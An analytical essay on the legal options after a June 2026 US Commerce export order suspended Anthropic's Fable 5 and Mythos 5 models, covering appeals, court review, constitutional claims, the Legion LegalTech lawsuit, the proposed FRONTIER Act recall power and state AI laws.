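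A company can appeal a BIS decision to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the agency, normally within 45 days. The decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. These rules may not cover a letter from the Commerce Secretary. If they do, Anthropic would have been asking the Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to overrule his boss, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

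Outsiders can press the department to change course, but the House members who questioned Lutnick's authority and the security experts who wanted the order reversed could not make him answer. Individual members of Congress cannot issue a subpoena, though a congressional committee can.

### What a court can review

People harmed by a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or skips a required step. ECRA bars most such suits over export controls, because section 4821 of title 50 exempts export-control functions from the APA's chapter on judicial review and from its rules on public comment.

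Courts can still hear claims that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The Ninth Circuit said so in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), which concerned an earlier export law with a similar bar on judicial review. But it is very hard to prove that an agency exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, made that claim after Commerce put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit found the company unlikely to succeed because it had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command in the statute. The Supreme Court has since compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last attempt.

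A judge who thought Commerce had merely misread "export" might therefore still have to leave the order standing. A better argument against the order is that Commerce apparently skipped the interagency process, but that would undermine only one of Lutnick's two legal grounds, and either is enough to support the order.

### Constitutional claims

An API provider could argue that an order like Lutnick's stops it from sending text to willing readers. Its customers could argue that they have a right to receive the text, citing a 1965 Supreme Court ruling on political mail from abroad. A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that they are. Even if they are, courts give great weight to national security. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, it assumed that the First Amendment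 applied and still found the government's reasons sufficient.

A provider would have a stronger claim if it could prove that officials were punishing it for its opinions. Judge Lin accepted such a claim over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that a company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. Rozenshtein records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. That would help a plaintiff a little, but Hegseth did not sign the Commerce letter, and his satisfaction is weak evidence of Lutnick's motives.

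Due process is probably the best constitutional argument. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Anthropic also had valuable property at stake, and it complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The government would answer that in an emergency it may act first and hear the owner afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1908, when Chicago wanted to destroy poultry that inspectors considered rotten. Much would then depend on whether officials had faced an emergency, which the two sides dispute.

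The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A company with a large claim would have to bring it in the Court of Federal Claims, and winning money there would not restore the model. An 18-day suspension makes a weak case, since the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Customers are in a worse position than providers. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output, including steel that Omnia had contracted to buy at a good price. The Court held that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract but had not taken it, and so owed Omnia nothing.

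### Emergency relief and the case for settling

A company that needs its model back before trial can ask for a preliminary injunction. It must show that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the government and the public.

Anthropic obtained its injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after filing suit. If it had sued Commerce on the evening of 12 June and the court had moved at the same pace, it would have obtained one on 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted the controls. Judges can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but few would want to restore foreign access to what officials called a cyberweapon before anyone had tested the two accounts of the jailbreak.

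The penalties also discourage companies from contesting an order. A person who wilfully violates ECRA can go to prison for up to 20 years, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Even a victory might not last, because Commerce could send a better-drafted letter the next day. A settlement could bring the model back and establish what the department wanted.

The government had its own reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. When Legion sued, Anthropic did not join the suit and pointed reporters to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". It had been far less conciliatory in March, when the Pentagon wanted it to give up two restrictions it regarded as matters of principle, whereas in June the government wanted a repair that engineers could make.

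### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion, a company in San Jose, California, uses Anthropic's models in its drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion's developers include Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have affected the company even if Anthropic could have checked every user's nationality.

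The company asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and argued that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". That argument fits the test for an injunction but sounds exaggerated for a model that had been public for only three days.

Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, and that giving customers access to a model does not release its technology. The IEEPA claim had an obvious weakness, because Lutnick had not relied on that law. Legion wanted to use IEEPA's broad exception for informational materials, but Harvard Law Review points out that the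 export regulations do not contain it. The government could also have invoked ECRA's bar on APA review, and *Omnia* would have been a problem for any claim based on the contract.

The government never had to make these arguments in public. It did not comment when Legion sued. Federal defendants normally have 60 days to answer a complaint, but Lutnick withdrew the controls after seven days. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No court decided whether the order was lawful.

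Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit, because courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and would always end too soon for a ruling, and Commerce had kept the option of reimposing the controls. But Legion would have been paying lawyers to establish a principle after getting its model back. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was "never just about Legion" and that other companies building on American AI faced the same threat. If those companies sue, their cases may also end before a court rules.

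### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace this improvised process with a statutory one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces it to their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, published seven weeks earlier. The bill kept the draft's part on frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

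Section 8 of the bill would create an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model. The table compares this power with the export order. Its description of the July version of the bill comes from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| | Export order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary |
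| What the Secretary must find | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, or a need to control an emerging technology | An imminent catastrophic risk, in writing; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order |
| Warning | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close |
| Duration | Until further notice | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable only on a fresh finding |
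| Conditions for lifting it | None required | The order must state them, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk passes |
| Challenge | An appeal inside Commerce, then very limited court review | A fast hearing in which the Secretary must justify the order, then the district court in Washington and the D.C. Circuit |
| Largest civil penalty | About $300,000 before inflation, or twice the value of the transaction | $10 million per violation per day |

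The developer would get reasons, a deadline and review by a judge, but these might not come quickly enough, since a provisional order could last more than twice as long as the Fable 5 shutdown.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary could issue an order only for a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Secretary could not use this power for harm spread across many users, even if a model's bad medical advice killed 500 people one at a time.

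An *imminent* catastrophic risk is loosely defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", where "present" describes the risk, not the harm. A Secretary could therefore argue that any model capable of contributing to a catastrophe already poses such a risk, even if nobody expects an attack soon.

The bill also leaves some doubt about Anthropic's main defence in June, that other models could do the same things. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which seems to favour that defence. But a separate exclusion covers public information only if people can find it somewhere "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not rely on that exclusion by pointing to a competitor's chatbot.

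An order could cover models already in use, because the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, which an API provider does for as long as it keeps the service running. The definition excludes access given mainly for evaluation, so an order limited to deployment would let outside testers continue. The June order had no such exception, and The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing.

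For open weights, the power would be effective mainly before publication. The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new risk assessment and public report. The Secretary could order a developer not to publish, or to take down its own download page. But an emergency order applies to a "frontier developer", so it would not bind Hugging Face as a host or somebody who had only downloaded the file. It might bind people who fine-tune a copy, because the computing total includes the original training run. On a literal reading, a hobbyist who spent $50 modifying a very large model could become a frontier developer.

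Section 8 would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should stop a Secretary from avoiding the hearing by sending an export-control letter. It might not have stopped Lutnick, who wrote about diversion to foreign military intelligence and could argue that diversion was a different ground.

Outside verifiers would supply some of the evidence. The largest developers would have to hire a private verifier licensed by Commerce. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, welcomes a "competitive market" of verifiers because technology moves faster than legislation. Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient verifier. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on independence.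 It would also require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem.

The fiercest argument about the earlier draft was over state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill was narrower, overriding new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan has since revised the bill again, and the news outlet Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the new version would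 leave stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Proposals for approval before release

Transformer describes two rival proposals that would also let the government block dangerous models through a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals was law by early December.

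Approval before release is the better tool for open weights, because a refusal comes before anyone has a copy. It is less useful for a fault that appears after release, as the Fable 5 jailbreak did, unless the regulator can also suspend an approval. Any such system also needs enough people to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposal for federal approval, argues that the requirement would be effective only if the government's testing centre, CAISI, could keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with only about five leading laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

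The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might recommend withdrawing a model, but a voluntary commitment gives the government no new power over a company that refuses.

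### State laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, contain no power to recall a model. Both follow the approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as emerging across jurisdictions, in which developers publish safety frameworks and carry them out. Large developers must also report serious incidents, and the state attorney general can seek fines. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

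SB 53 could still indirectly pressure a developer to withdraw a model. A company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised to withdraw a model at a certain danger threshold, California could fine the company for keeping the model online past that point. This also gives companies a reason to leave such promises out of their frameworks.

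An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, went further. Passed by the legislature in August 2024, it would have required developers of the most expensive models to build in, before training, the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Developers would also have had to describe when they would use a shutdown, taking into account whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Later proposals mostly leave out this kind of preparation.

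Its shutdown clause alarmed supporters of open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model somebody could later switch off. But by the time the bill passed, the clause covered only models and derivatives the developer still controlled, which excluded downloaded copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

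### Should Congress create a recall power?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something like a recall law only days before the export order. In a June essay quoted by Rozenshtein, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein agrees that Congress must set standards and a process if the government is going to decide which models can operate. Amodei has a commercial interest here, since a large company can afford an approval process that might keep smaller rivals out, but that process could also have stopped his own product.

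Speed is the weakest reason for a new law, because the export letter took both models offline within hours. Equal treatment is a better reason, since Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If a statute made officials apply the same test to every developer, Anthropic could argue that it had been singled out, and the government could show why Mythos was different. Requiring officials to justify the order at a hearing would also have brought out Amazon's report and what CAISI's researchers thought of the original safeguards.

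Kessler doubts that more regulation brings more security. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the Great American AI Act. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other companies that defended open models in July could also argue that a recall power might discourage developers from publishing weights.

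Officials could also make mistakes. Anthropic warned in its 12 June statement that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, "it would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion would largely meet this objection but leave the government without an emergency power over many lesser dangers.

Political misuse is the harder problem. A hostile administration could abuse a recall law, but it can already send an export-control letter, with fewer limits and almost no review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the decision would still belong to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee whom the President can dismiss and who could act for 45 days on a preliminary determination. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a technical finding from someone the Secretary cannot dismiss, at least before an order lasts longer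 than a week or two. This would cause little delay in a real emergency, because the model would already be offline while the experts examined it.
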